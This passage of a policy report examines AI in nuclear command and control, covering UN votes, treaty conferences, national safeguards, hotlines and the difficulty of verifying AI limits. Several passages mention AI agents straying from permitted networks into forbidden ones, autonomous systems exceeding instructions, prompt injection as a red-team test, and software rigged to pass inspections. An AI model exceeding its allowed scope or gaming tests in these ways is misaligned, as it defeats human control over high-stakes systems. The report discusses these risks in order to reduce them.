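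That explanation concerned the general resolution, but the same attitude would explain why the United States opposed the nuclear one, even though that resolution cites its agreement with China on human control. The United States may accept the principle but reject the Assembly as the body to develop it. In the committee's nuclear debate, the US delegate said that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements", and blamed China and Russia for refusing serious arms control.

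#### France, the United Kingdom and China

The French and British positions are harder to explain. Neither country opposed the general resolution or abstained on it, so they do not appear to share the American objection to UN work on military AI. They objected to something specifically in the nuclear text, even though its preamble quotes their own policy.

The three Western nuclear powers probably objected more to the resolution's operative paragraphs than to its language on disarmament. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a joint statement for the three, describes a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. France and the United Kingdom had promised human control over the actions they judge critical, while the resolution demands it over whole systems. The resolution also asks nuclear-weapon states to put their policies into practice publicly and to report on the mechanisms.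 A detailed account of where people check a computer's output would also show an adversary where they do not. These are inferences from the resolution's wording and the votes.

China's abstention may have a similar cause. On 30 October its delegate objected that a Japanese resolution on disarmament tried to turn nuclear transparency into a uniform standard, and said that states should decide on such measures voluntarily and according to their own circumstances. The AI text makes reporting voluntary and has an exception for national security, which may be why China abstained rather than voting against it.

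Egypt and Zimbabwe supported the resolution but objected to the word "possible" in its title, because they consider the risks real. Zimbabwe also worried that a demand for human control might be read as approval of nuclear weapons as long as people fire them, and said that its vote was not a licence to use or threaten to use them.

RSIS thinks the resolution has nonetheless created an important platform for further dialogue. The resolution's fourth paragraph put the subject on the provisional agenda of the session that began in September 2026. India made its statement in October 2026, during that session's debate on nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the Assembly has since adopted a second resolution on AI and NC3.

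### The treaty conferences of 2026

States also met in 2026 under two other treaties with very different memberships. The NPT includes the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and most other countries, but India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. In October 2025 the three Western nuclear powers said they wanted its 2026 review conference to succeed. The conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press (2026). Delegates may have discussed AI, but they reached no agreement that could commit the five nuclear-weapon states to human control.

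The dispute over the conference continued in October 2026, when the First Committee approved a Japanese-led resolution that noted the conference's failure and called on the nuclear-weapon states to fully implement their disarmament obligations. Of the five, China and Russia voted against it, while the United States and France abstained. Amid this dispute, the five would have found it hard to agree on a joint text even about a principle that four of them accept.

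None of the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021, has nuclear weapons, so they can agree on strong language. On 4 December 2026, at the end of the treaty's first review conference, they warned that AI and other new technologies in nuclear command and early-warning systems could increase nuclear risks, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Because the declaration mentions early warning explicitly, it clearly covers warning sensors. The General Assembly's text leaves this unclear, since not every government counts those sensors as part of NC3.

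According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, 26 states that had signed the treaty but not ratified it also attended, as did 46 observers. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The conference's supporters argue that it can still influence them. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, pointed out that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans and that France had extended its compensation law, and said both governments knew the issue was important to the conference. Even if the conference did influence those decisions, compensating test victims is a much easier concession than changing how a state controls its nuclear forces.

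## What safeguards could a nuclear-armed state adopt on its own?

A government can make its nuclear forces safer without waiting for the UN or a rival to act. It could review its systems, test new software more thoroughly, keep AI out of some tasks or give its leader more time to decide. Proposals for such measures rarely include cost estimates, so the costs in the table are rough judgements.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Who would carry it out | Main cost |
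|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review | Weaknesses that nobody has looked for | An independent panel with security clearances | Expert time, then the repairs |
| Risk assessment before adoption | A command adopts a tool without knowing how it fails | Nuclear and AI offices in the defence ministry | Delay |
| Testing with crews | Software works alone but misleads the people using it | Nuclear commands and outside testers | Exercise time and realistic secret data |
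| Separate channel without AI | One error spreads through every source | Warning centres and intelligence agencies | Duplicate staff and equipment |
| Disclosure | Leaders mistake AI output for independent evidence | Whoever drafts the assessment | Staff time; readers may ignore the labels |
| Limits by function | A model or agent acts where nobody can undo the error | Designers and network managers | Lost speed and convenience |
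| Operator training | People trust the tool too much or forget how to work without it | Military schools and commands | Training time |
| Audits and reports | Officials ignore their own rules | Inspectors and legislators | Staff time and a risk of leaks |
| Longer decision time | A leader acts on a false or incomplete warning | Political leaders and military planners | From staff time to new missiles; possibly weaker deterrence |

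### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes a fail-safe review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives examples of the measures these reviews cover, including coded locks, switches that prevent detonation even if other safety steps fail, and the rule that no single person can launch or detonate a weapon.

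Defense Secretary Richard Cheney chartered an American review, led by Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, that reported in 1992. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the committee's study groups examined policy, weapon systems, the command and control system, coded locks, and devices that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch. The committee also heard from outside experts, considered dissenting views, and used red teams, which look for weaknesses as an attacker would.

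*Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) credits the review with more than 50 steps. Outsiders can confirm few of them because large parts of the report are still secret. NTI found compelling evidence that the Pentagon followed the advice to put coded locks on its missile submarines, and secondary sources say the work was finished in 1996 or 1997. NTI found little about the devices for destroying missiles in flight, or about most of the improvements to command and control. New locks may have seemed less risky then than they would today, because the committee thought the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared.

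Congress ordered another independent review, modelled on the first, in the defence authorisation act for 2022. The Pentagon's plan for it covered NC3 and the warning systems as well as the weapons. NTI says the review ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress. That was before OpenAI announced it would supply models to the national laboratories, and before STRATCOM's commander told the Senate about his plans for machine learning.

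In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for a new generation of reviews in every nuclear-armed state. She argues that AI may undermine three assumptions that earlier reviewers could make: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. She also points out that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review panel would therefore need experts from both fields.

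The panel would also need a remit wide enough to trace information from its source to the leader's briefing, whichever agency owned the software. A panel that inspected only official NC3 equipment would have missed the chatbot behind the false report about the Chinese ship.

Some governments will not allow any outside review. For them, *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* (Bianco and Paul, 2024) proposes a checklist of open-ended questions that officials can answer in private. It would cost little and reveal nothing to a rival, but the officials would be judging their own work.

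### A framework for deciding what to adopt

A fail-safe review examines the systems a state already has, but the state must also decide whether to adopt new tools. Participants in a February 2025 workshop knew of no official American guidance or metrics for that decision, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

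The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that five bodies write a common standard: STRATCOM, the NNSA, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the Pentagon's policy office, and its office for nuclear deterrence policy and programmes. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply the standard to particular systems. DARPA and the digital office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where the defence and energy departments settle requirements and trade-offs for the arsenal.

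The standard would have at least three criteria:

- **Confabulation.** Testers would measure how often a model confidently presents false content. They would use data like those it would meet in service, which may be highly secret.
- **Human–AI interaction.** Testers would watch real operators use the tool under realistic conditions and look for automation bias and weak oversight.
- **Information security.** Red teams would attack the system with known methods, such as instructions hidden in the material a model reads.

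The tests are sensible, but the proposal sets no passing standard and does not clearly give anyone the power to reject a tool. STRATCOM would help judge software it wants to use. The five bodies do not include the intelligence agencies, although their reports may introduce AI errors into nuclear assessments. The first criterion also suits language models better than programs that classify radar tracks, which need limits on false alarms and missed detections instead.

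### Testing for events that almost never happen

The United States already tests parts of its command system. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* mentions simulated electronic launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year, but the performance data are secret. It adds that AI-enabled NC3 would need measures that the current STRATCOM instruction lacks, including a measure of how reliable the algorithms are.

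An article in War on the Rocks proposes that a state keep the likelihood of an accidental launch below an acceptable threshold, a goal borrowed from the regulation of civil nuclear power. Assessors would estimate that likelihood for the AI and non-AI systems as a whole.

Nobody could check such a threshold by waiting for accidents. If a failure has probability *p* in each trial, the number of failure-free trials needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher is about:

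*n* = 3 / *p*

Showing by observation alone that a system meets a limit of one accidental launch in 100,000 years would require 300,000 years without one. Assessors would instead have to estimate the chance of failure at each stage and combine the results.

Suppose a convincing false warning occurs once every ten years, officers fail to reject it 1 time in 100, and the President then orders a launch 1 time in 100. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is 1 in 100,000. A new AI filter passes every test of its own accuracy and halves the number of these false warnings, but officers trust it and fail to reject 1 in 10 of those that remain. The yearly risk rises to 1 in 20,000, five times what it was.

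These numbers are invented, but they show why testers need to include the crew. A command could check the officers' error rate by hiding false warnings in about 300 exercises. It could not do the same with a President, so its estimate of the President's error rate would always be a guess. A calculated risk of accidental launch is therefore more useful for comparing two designs than for proving that either is safe.

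### Four uses, four levels of control

In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Hruby and Miller argue that AI in nuclear-weapon systems is neither all good nor all bad, and that each application needs its own assessment. The table assesses four uses separately. The sorting is illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably change some entries.

| Use | Consequence of an error | Can people reverse it? | Can developers test it? | Control it would warrant |
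|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance prediction | A wasted repair or an unready missile | Usually, by inspecting the part | Yes, against later inspections | Ordinary testing; an engineer signs off safety-critical work |
| Sensor filtering | A false warning or a missed attack | Only for minutes, and only if the raw data survive | Partly; there are many recorded launches but no recorded nuclear attack | A separate channel without AI; tests with crews; new tests after every update |
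| Option ranking | A leader overlooks a better choice | Until the order goes out | Poorly; nobody knows the right answers | Advice only, with a label; staff draft their own options first |
| Launch execution | Nuclear war | No | The machinery, yes; the judgement to launch, no | No AI; simple code that acts only on an authenticated human order |

A state should not average the three ratings. It could still be right to ban launch software that has passed a million technical tests, because the software could make a mistake once deployed, and nobody can recall a launched missile.

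Sensor filtering is the hardest use to classify. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop counted early warning among the low-stakes uses, but they meant older, rule-based software that merges data streams. The Federation's framework treats AI in early warning as a much more serious risk. A rule should therefore specify the type of software as well as the function.

Peters would let commanders use a model, as one input among several, to compare strike options by how likely each is to end a war or widen it. The table allows this use. Having staff write their own list first takes some time, but it gives them something to compare with the model's.

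AI agents need a further limit because they can move from a permitted task to a forbidden one. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, proposes automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He suggests that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks about them, though any state could install its own. One simple form is a link that carries data out to an analysis tool but cannot carry commands back. The link would limit what an agent can do, but a language model receiving the data could still give an officer misleading advice.

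### Keeping people able to disagree

Officers can question an AI assessment only if they know that AI produced it and have something else to check it against. The Federation of American Scientists workshop report recommends separating human controls from machine-derived inputs as NC3 is modernised. The same principle could apply to written assessments, where a useful label would name the tool, the original sources and the person who checked them. A label with only the words "AI-assisted" would soon appear on nearly everything, and readers would stop noticing it.

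How a system presents information also matters. In a paper in the same report, Jon Wolfsthal imagines the same satellite picture displayed with either a green box labeled "missile fueling identified" or a flashing red box labeled "missile launch preparation detected". Both labels could be accurate. A command could test such displays on its officers before choosing one.

The separate channel has to include analysts as well as sensors, so that a second opinion does not come from the same model as the first. Keeping a few analysts who work from the original material would be slower and more expensive, and they would usually only confirm what the software had found, so the channel would be easy to cut from a budget.

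Training protects the same ability. Bianco and Paul warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it stops working. CNA, an American research organisation, lists unskilled use and loss of skill among the risks. Military commands could regularly run exercises with the AI switched off, and others in which it gives wrong answers with high confidence. The crisis simulation described earlier gives some support for the second kind of exercise.

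### Audits and reports to legislatures

Kimball would require military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on how they reduce the risks. Independent auditors would check that the armed forces follow best practice. He does not say who should receive the reports. In the United States, the congressional defence committees could receive them in secret, as Congress received the 2024 review.

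A good report would be specific enough for legislators to notice a change from one year to the next. It could list each tool, its function, the date of its last test and any incident in which it misled someone. Auditors could then check the list against a few past briefings. The main danger is that the list would show a spy which software to attack. A short secret report to a few cleared legislators would reduce that risk, but the public would then have to rely on those legislators to examine it carefully.

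Outside audits would be harder to arrange in China or Russia, where the legislature does not hold the armed forces to account. But the leaders of both countries would still benefit from honest inspections, because a general who has promised a working system may hide its faults.

### More time to decide

Most of these measures make a bad warning less likely or easier to spot. A state can also make sure its leader does not have to act quickly on a warning. Congress ordered a study of how to give the President more time, and researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses carried it out (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*).

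They thought preparation would bring the most benefit for the least money. Officials could write a crisis handbook that sets out each rival's weapons, the ways a war might escalate and the decisions a President might face. This would take only staff time. Senior advisers could practise every year, with a former politician standing in if the President was too busy to attend. The obstacles are full diaries and the fear that a poor performance would leak.

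They also expected that better warning of a rival's preparations to use nuclear weapons would gain more time than better sensors for detecting the launch itself. Many sensor upgrades would be relatively costly and gain little time. This weakens one of the main arguments for AI in missile warning. AI could also look for signs of preparation, but it would then be judging intent, which is much harder to test than launch detection.

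A more drastic step is to give up the option of launching on warning. Kimball wants states to move away from prompt retaliation and agree that the only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Chambers and colleagues reject giving up prompt launch because it would remove an option in extreme circumstances and weaken deterrence. They also oppose de-alerting, which means physically changing missiles so that they cannot be launched for hours or days. They argue that in a crisis both sides might race to make their missiles ready again, and Russia would have a reason to strike before the United States had finished. Crews might also lose their skills.

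The last two objections do not apply to a state that keeps its missiles ready but rules out launching them on sensor reports alone. The United States also seems unlikely to lose much deterrence by adopting this policy. Chambers and colleagues call its forces highly survivable and note that each silo missile carries a single warhead, so the country would lose fewer warheads by riding out an attack. They value the silos mainly because an attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets. An attacker would still have to hit them if the President had promised to wait, though it could be surer of destroying the missiles inside.

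The promise would be safe only if orders could still reach the submarines after an attack. A state would therefore have to invest first in NC3 that can survive one, which Chambers and colleagues recommend anyway. A state with few submarines and vulnerable launchers could lose most of its arsenal by waiting, so it would need safer forces before it could sensibly make the same promise. The United Kingdom, whose nuclear missiles are all on submarines, would give up almost nothing by making the promise.

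If the United States promised not to launch nuclear weapons before the first explosion of an attack, a rival could not verify the promise, and a President could reverse it within minutes. The promise could still prevent a mistaken American launch, because officers would stop preparing the President to launch on warning alone.

### The risk of keeping AI out

Restrictions can also do harm. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that well-implemented AI could improve early warning and make second-strike forces more resilient. A state that banned AI from NC3 would lose both benefits. It might also keep old equipment for longer, which can fail too, as a faulty chip did in 1980.

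A complete ban could also be hard to apply. The Federation of American Scientists workshop report predicts that AI will become part of ordinary computing and so enter core NC3 systems by default. If every new radio or network switch included some machine learning, a complete ban would block routine replacements or force the armed forces to pay for special versions.

This argument is strong against a blanket ban but weaker as support for any particular AI tool. NORAD dealt with the 1980 fault without AI. A fair test would compare an AI tool with both the equipment it would replace and the best new system without AI. The workshop report recommends also comparing it with changes in doctrine and organisation, which may save as much time at less risk.

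Much of American NC3 is still too old to run modern AI, so the Pentagon has time to make these comparisons before it settles the new designs. Including a separate channel or a one-way link in those designs would probably cost much less than adding one to a finished system.

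## What could nuclear-armed states agree, and could it be verified?

Nuclear-armed states could probably agree soon on common terminology, warnings about incidents and better hotlines, because none of these requires them to inspect each other's software. A ban on automated launch would be easy to write but hard to verify. Inspectors could check the crews, switches and procedures around a launch system, but they could not be sure how the system's software would behave in a war or whether a second system existed elsewhere.

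The table orders the main proposals by how much they ask of a government.

| Proposal | What a state would promise | Main benefit | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | To use terms such as "human control" in an agreed sense | Nobody can hide a loophole in a familiar phrase | Years of talks may only record disagreement |
| Declarations | To leave decisions on nuclear use to people | A public standard that rivals can cite | It costs nothing and nobody can check it |
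| Exchange of doctrine and safety practice | To explain its AI policy and share testing methods | A rival's forces become less prone to accidents | It may expose weaknesses or help a rival |
| Incident notification and hotlines | To tell the other side when an AI system goes wrong | An accident looks less like an attack | The caller may not know what happened, and the other side may not answer |
| No autonomous attacks on NC3 | To let only people start such attacks | An AI error is less likely to start a nuclear crisis | The victim cannot tell who or what started the attack |
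| Moratorium on advanced models in NC3 | To keep high-risk models out for a time | Time for testing | It delays useful tools, and a breach would be invisible |
| Binding ban on automated launch | Never to let a machine order a launch | It rules out the most dangerous use before anyone depends on it | A state could hide such a system, and some may want one |

### Definitions, declarations and shared practice

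American and Chinese experts have worked on definitions for years. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts, since October 2019. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), it had met 14 times by June 2026. The two teams wrote parallel lists of terms, and Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* gives the American definitions. The lists help each side understand the other, but they do not commit either to a common meaning.

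Tianjiao Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", which would be harder to reach. Su and colleagues report that in talks on autonomous conventional weapons, Russia called any notion of "meaningful" control inappropriate, while the United States prefers to speak of human judgement. Negotiators could avoid the dispute by specifying who confirms a warning, who chooses an option and who sends the order. In Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua similarly suggests breaking nuclear operations into steps and looking for the risks in each.

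Declarations are the next step up. Before the Beijing summit in May, CNAS (2026) proposed that President Trump reaffirm with Xi the 2024 commitment to human control. Sun proposes that China and the United States encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle. Britain and France have already made a broader promise, so the main gain would be a pledge from Russia. This is conceivable, since the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", though "currently" implies that this could change.

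Su and colleagues also suggest reviving the sentence on nuclear decisions that the United States dropped from its 2023 declaration on military AI. They say it was dropped because officials from states without nuclear weapons had questioned the principle, saying privately that it might legitimise nuclear use as long as people ordered it. A new text could meet this concern by stating that it does not approve any use of nuclear weapons.

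AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi found their promise easy to make because neither would have considered handing the launch decision to a machine. CNAS describes the negotiation as a year of "grinding diplomacy", but poor relations between the two countries may explain that. The argument is sound for the launch decision, but a promise about who checks a warning would be harder to make and would therefore reveal more about a government's intentions.

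Nuclear-armed states could also each publish their strategy for AI in nuclear forces and share their best safety practices, as Su and colleagues propose, citing past cooperation on coded locks on nuclear weapons. A state benefits when its rival's locks and warning software work. Officials could explain how they test crews with false warnings without describing the software. But a rival might use good testing methods to field a more capable system sooner, and Sun doubts that either country will accept much transparency about nuclear systems in the near term. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao suggests beginning with an academic discussion of a hierarchy of risks, an idea of Melanie Sisson's, which would not require states to reveal secrets.

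### Hotlines and the 1963 precedent

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Sisson and Jiang each contributed a paper to Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). The Straits Times reports that Jiang proposed a dedicated US–China military hotline for AI incidents. He fears that one country's defensive AI will respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country will mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating, since it may need days to trace what its own AI agents have done.

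The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. War on the Rocks recounts that Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 they extended the centers' role to cyber incidents. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

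A less famous agreement, from 1971, is more relevant to AI. Each side promised to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning system detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. A modern version could also cover serious failures of AI software in these systems.

The comparison with 1963 fails partly because leaders used the old hotline in crises that lasted days. CNAS (2021) noted that scholars in both countries have warned that AI could push combat beyond the pace of human control. Two automated cyber defences could finish an exchange before anyone picked up a telephone, and the hotline could then only help to prevent a further response by people.

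Moscow also answered, but in February 2023 Chinese officials refused American calls about the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by The Straits Times, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days or longer. An AI hotline would therefore need technical staff with standing permission to pass on facts before their leaders have decided what to say.

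Regular meetings might build that practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They find that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But political crises tend to close these channels just when an accident would be most dangerous. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

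### Rules against attacking NC3

Su and colleagues doubt that states will accept blanket bans on capabilities, because each hopes for an advantage. They suggest rules for behaviour instead, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. This US–Soviet agreement told captains how to act when their ships met, without limiting the size of either navy. It forbade captains to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. A second agreement, signed in 1989, went further by barring each side's armed forces in peacetime from interfering with the other's command and control networks in ways that could hurt people or damage equipment.

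The naval rules worked partly because a captain could see the other ship, read its flag and photograph what it did. Both navies also wanted to avoid collisions. Hostile software does not show who planted it, and the side that planted it may expect to gain from it. A ban on interfering with networks is therefore much harder to enforce than a ban on aiming guns.

Sisson proposes that only people be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. She reasons that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might be unable to tell that this had happened. Jiang wants red lines that bar AI from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems or deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, along with protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government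 has endorsed these proposals.

Both texts still let a general order an attack on the other side's NC3. Neither military gives up an option, which makes the pledge easier to accept, but the pledge also prevents less, because such an attack would alarm the victim just as much. India and Pakistan went further in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations at all, and they exchange lists of the protected sites every January. Those sites are reactors and fuel plants, however, and a list of command posts would give the other side a list of targets. The United States also uses most of its NC3 systems for conventional operations, so an enemy that promised not to attack them would have to leave much of the American war effort alone.

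The wording would need to cover an agent that moves from its assigned network into a missile-warning network, where a person has started the operation but nobody has chosen that target. A safer rule would require a person to approve each network by name and the agent to stay within the approved networks. Deciding whether the rule should cover spying is harder, because both governments probably want to keep watching for signs of a launch.

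### A moratorium and a ban

In a 2023 study for the European Leadership Network, Saltini proposed a moratorium on putting high-risk models into NC3. A pause would be most useful now, while the United States is still designing much of its new NC3. It could also reduce the fear of falling behind, which may lead commands to adopt software before testing it properly.

Sun considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 "unrealistic" and wants both countries to weigh its possible benefits. His objection applies less to a temporary limit on a narrow class of models. Peters disagrees with the moratorium more directly, because he wants American planners to use language models now to study how a war might escalate. A workable moratorium would have to specify the models and functions it covers and set a date or test for ending it. It would not cover tools outside NC3.

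Su and colleagues suggest that a binding ban start with autonomous nuclear weapon systems, since no state is thought to operate one yet. Kimball also favours a formal or binding commitment to human control. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 offers possible wording. It would have barred the use of government money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system".

An international version would be harder to draft. Cruise missiles already steer themselves after launch, so the text would have to distinguish the decision to launch from guidance in flight. Su and colleagues think the ban might need to cover every autonomous platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise call its system conventional. That would include some future combat drones, and air forces would resist it. Russia would probably also object if the ban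 covered its Poseidon underwater drone.

Whether Perimeter complied would depend on how much discretion the officer in the bunker really has, which outsiders cannot see. Russia might also resist a ban because it needs such a system more than the United States does, a difference that former American arms control officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*.

### Why software is hard to inspect

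cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a European think-tank paper, calls for internationally verifiable commitments on military AI. Older treaties could rely on counting, because a missile silo is large, takes months to build and is visible from space. Software has none of these properties. An engineer can copy or replace it in minutes, and the same program can serve a permitted purpose or a forbidden one. Suppose a program matches each warning to a prepared war plan and shows the result to an officer. Sending that result straight to the launch network might take only a few more lines of code.

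Inspection could also make nuclear forces less safe. An inspector who read the code that checks launch orders might find a way to block a real order or forge one. A state that feared this would refuse access, even if it were complying with the agreement.

Inspectors might learn little from reading a machine-learning system's code, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. They could test the system, but *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), a paper on AI in battlefield weapons, warns of poor reliability in unfamiliar environments. A system that behaved well in a demonstration might behave differently in a war. Its owner could also rig it to pass the test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test.

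A short calculation shows why more visits would not solve the problem. Suppose a state has *N* launch sites, *k* of them contain forbidden software and inspectors visit *n* at random. The chance that they visit at least one offending site is:

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic forces, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. If five of 100 sites were in breach, inspectors visiting 18 different sites at random would have a 64 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the five. That would be a serious deterrent if inspectors always recognised a breach, but if they recognised forbidden software only one time in ten, the chance of catching it would fall to about 9 per cent. A state could also put the software in one central computer that inspectors never visit.

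### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could learn more from the people and equipment around the software.

| What they could check | What it could show | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | Which steps the rules reserve for people | Keep different orders for wartime |
| Demonstrations | Whether the system stays idle during a simulated attack if nobody acts | Install other software for the day |
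| Physical interlocks | Whether a launch needs a switch that software cannot operate | Build a second launch path elsewhere |
| Test records | Whether the state tests its software and crews as promised | Forge records or leave out failures |
| Personnel | Whether trained crews still staff the launch posts | Tell the crews to obey the machine |
| Observed behaviour | How forces react in exercises and crises | Save the forbidden system for a real war |

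Physical interlocks are the most promising option. If a launch circuit has a gap that only a hand-turned switch can close, an inspector can confirm this by following the wires, without reading any code. Tamper-evident seals could show whether anyone had altered the switch between visits. The two sides could practise inspections on retired equipment first, which would expose fewer secrets. These measures would not rule out a second launch path, but a state would have to build, test and staff one, and each step would give its rival's intelligence agencies a chance to detect it.

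Software is easy to change after an inspection, but cryptography could help detect changes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different string. A state could demonstrate a program, record its hash and later compute the hash again to show that the program had not changed, without revealing the code. Inspectors would still have to trust the machine that computed the hash, and a matching hash would not show that the program was safe.

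Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a column by a former US nuclear command officer, argues that arms control nobody can verify is "theater". It proposes rules about observable behaviour, military deployment, prohibited missions and thresholds for computing power. Computing thresholds are suited to limiting the largest AI models, which need big data centres for training, but they would do little against automated launch, which the Soviet Union attempted with 1980s computers.

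### When an unverifiable promise is still worth making

How much verification matters depends on what a state would lose if it kept its word and its rival cheated. If the United States left launch decisions to people while Russia secretly automated its own, American submarines could still retaliate. Americans would face a greater risk of a mistaken Russian launch, but they would face that risk without an agreement too. Under a limit on warheads, by contrast, the honest side could end up with the weaker force. The moratorium falls between these cases, because if language models improved planning, a side that kept them out would plan less well than a rival that cheated.

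Some breaches would also lose much of their value if kept secret. A state that automates its weapons to frighten a rival has to tell the rival, but a state that only wants to be sure of retaliating can stay silent. A ban would therefore offer the least protection against a new system like Perimeter.

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks on crisis channels and even a consensus on military systems, but warns the United States not to let them drift towards enforceable limits. It observes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began as talks. The convention is a strong example because it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it. But R Street worries mainly that limits on American AI companies would let other countries catch up, and a ban on automated launch would not limit those companies.

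Sceptics of unverifiable pledges have a stronger case against agreements that would lead a government to relax its precautions. If American commanders removed a safeguard because China had promised not to let AI agents attack their networks, they would be worse off than with no promise. War on the Rocks adds that states can easily abandon voluntary measures. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces required by the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. But such a withdrawal can be a useful warning.

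### Choosing a forum after New START

New START expired in February 2026, and according to War on the Rocks, the great powers have little appetite for new arms control agreements. The treaty's end had little direct effect on AI limits, because it counted missiles, bombers and warheads, did not regulate decision software and never included China. Its inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. But the United States and Russia lost a legal framework with trained inspectors and a standing commission, and they might have added a demonstration of launch controls to it. They would now have to negotiate even the rules for a visit.

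Su and colleagues think a new forum devoted to AI and nuclear weapons is unrealistic, and each existing forum leaves out at least one nuclear-armed state. The United States and China already have an official channel, but it excludes Russia. Talks among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states would include Russia, but not India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Su and colleagues propose developing ideas in less formal settings, such as the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, and then taking them to the five or to a UN body. Pakistan has endorsed a text from those summits that mentions nuclear weapons, which suggests that such settings can involve states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

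Unofficial experts can draft texts, but they cannot make governments use them. Jiang (2026) writes that the US–China Track II dialogue drew attention to entanglement between cyber and nuclear systems, yet its points did not appear in what the two governments agreed. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that nothing can replace direct talks between governments, however modest at first. The two bureaucracies do not match well, because China's foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, while in Washington the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for it.

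India and Pakistan may need an AI hotline most urgently, and they could set one up without waiting for the larger powers. AI-generated videos and disinformation spread during their conflict in May 2025. Missiles would take only a few minutes to fly between them, so a call after a launch would probably come too late. The hotline would be most useful before any launch, when one government could tell the other that a video of its leader ordering an attack was fake.
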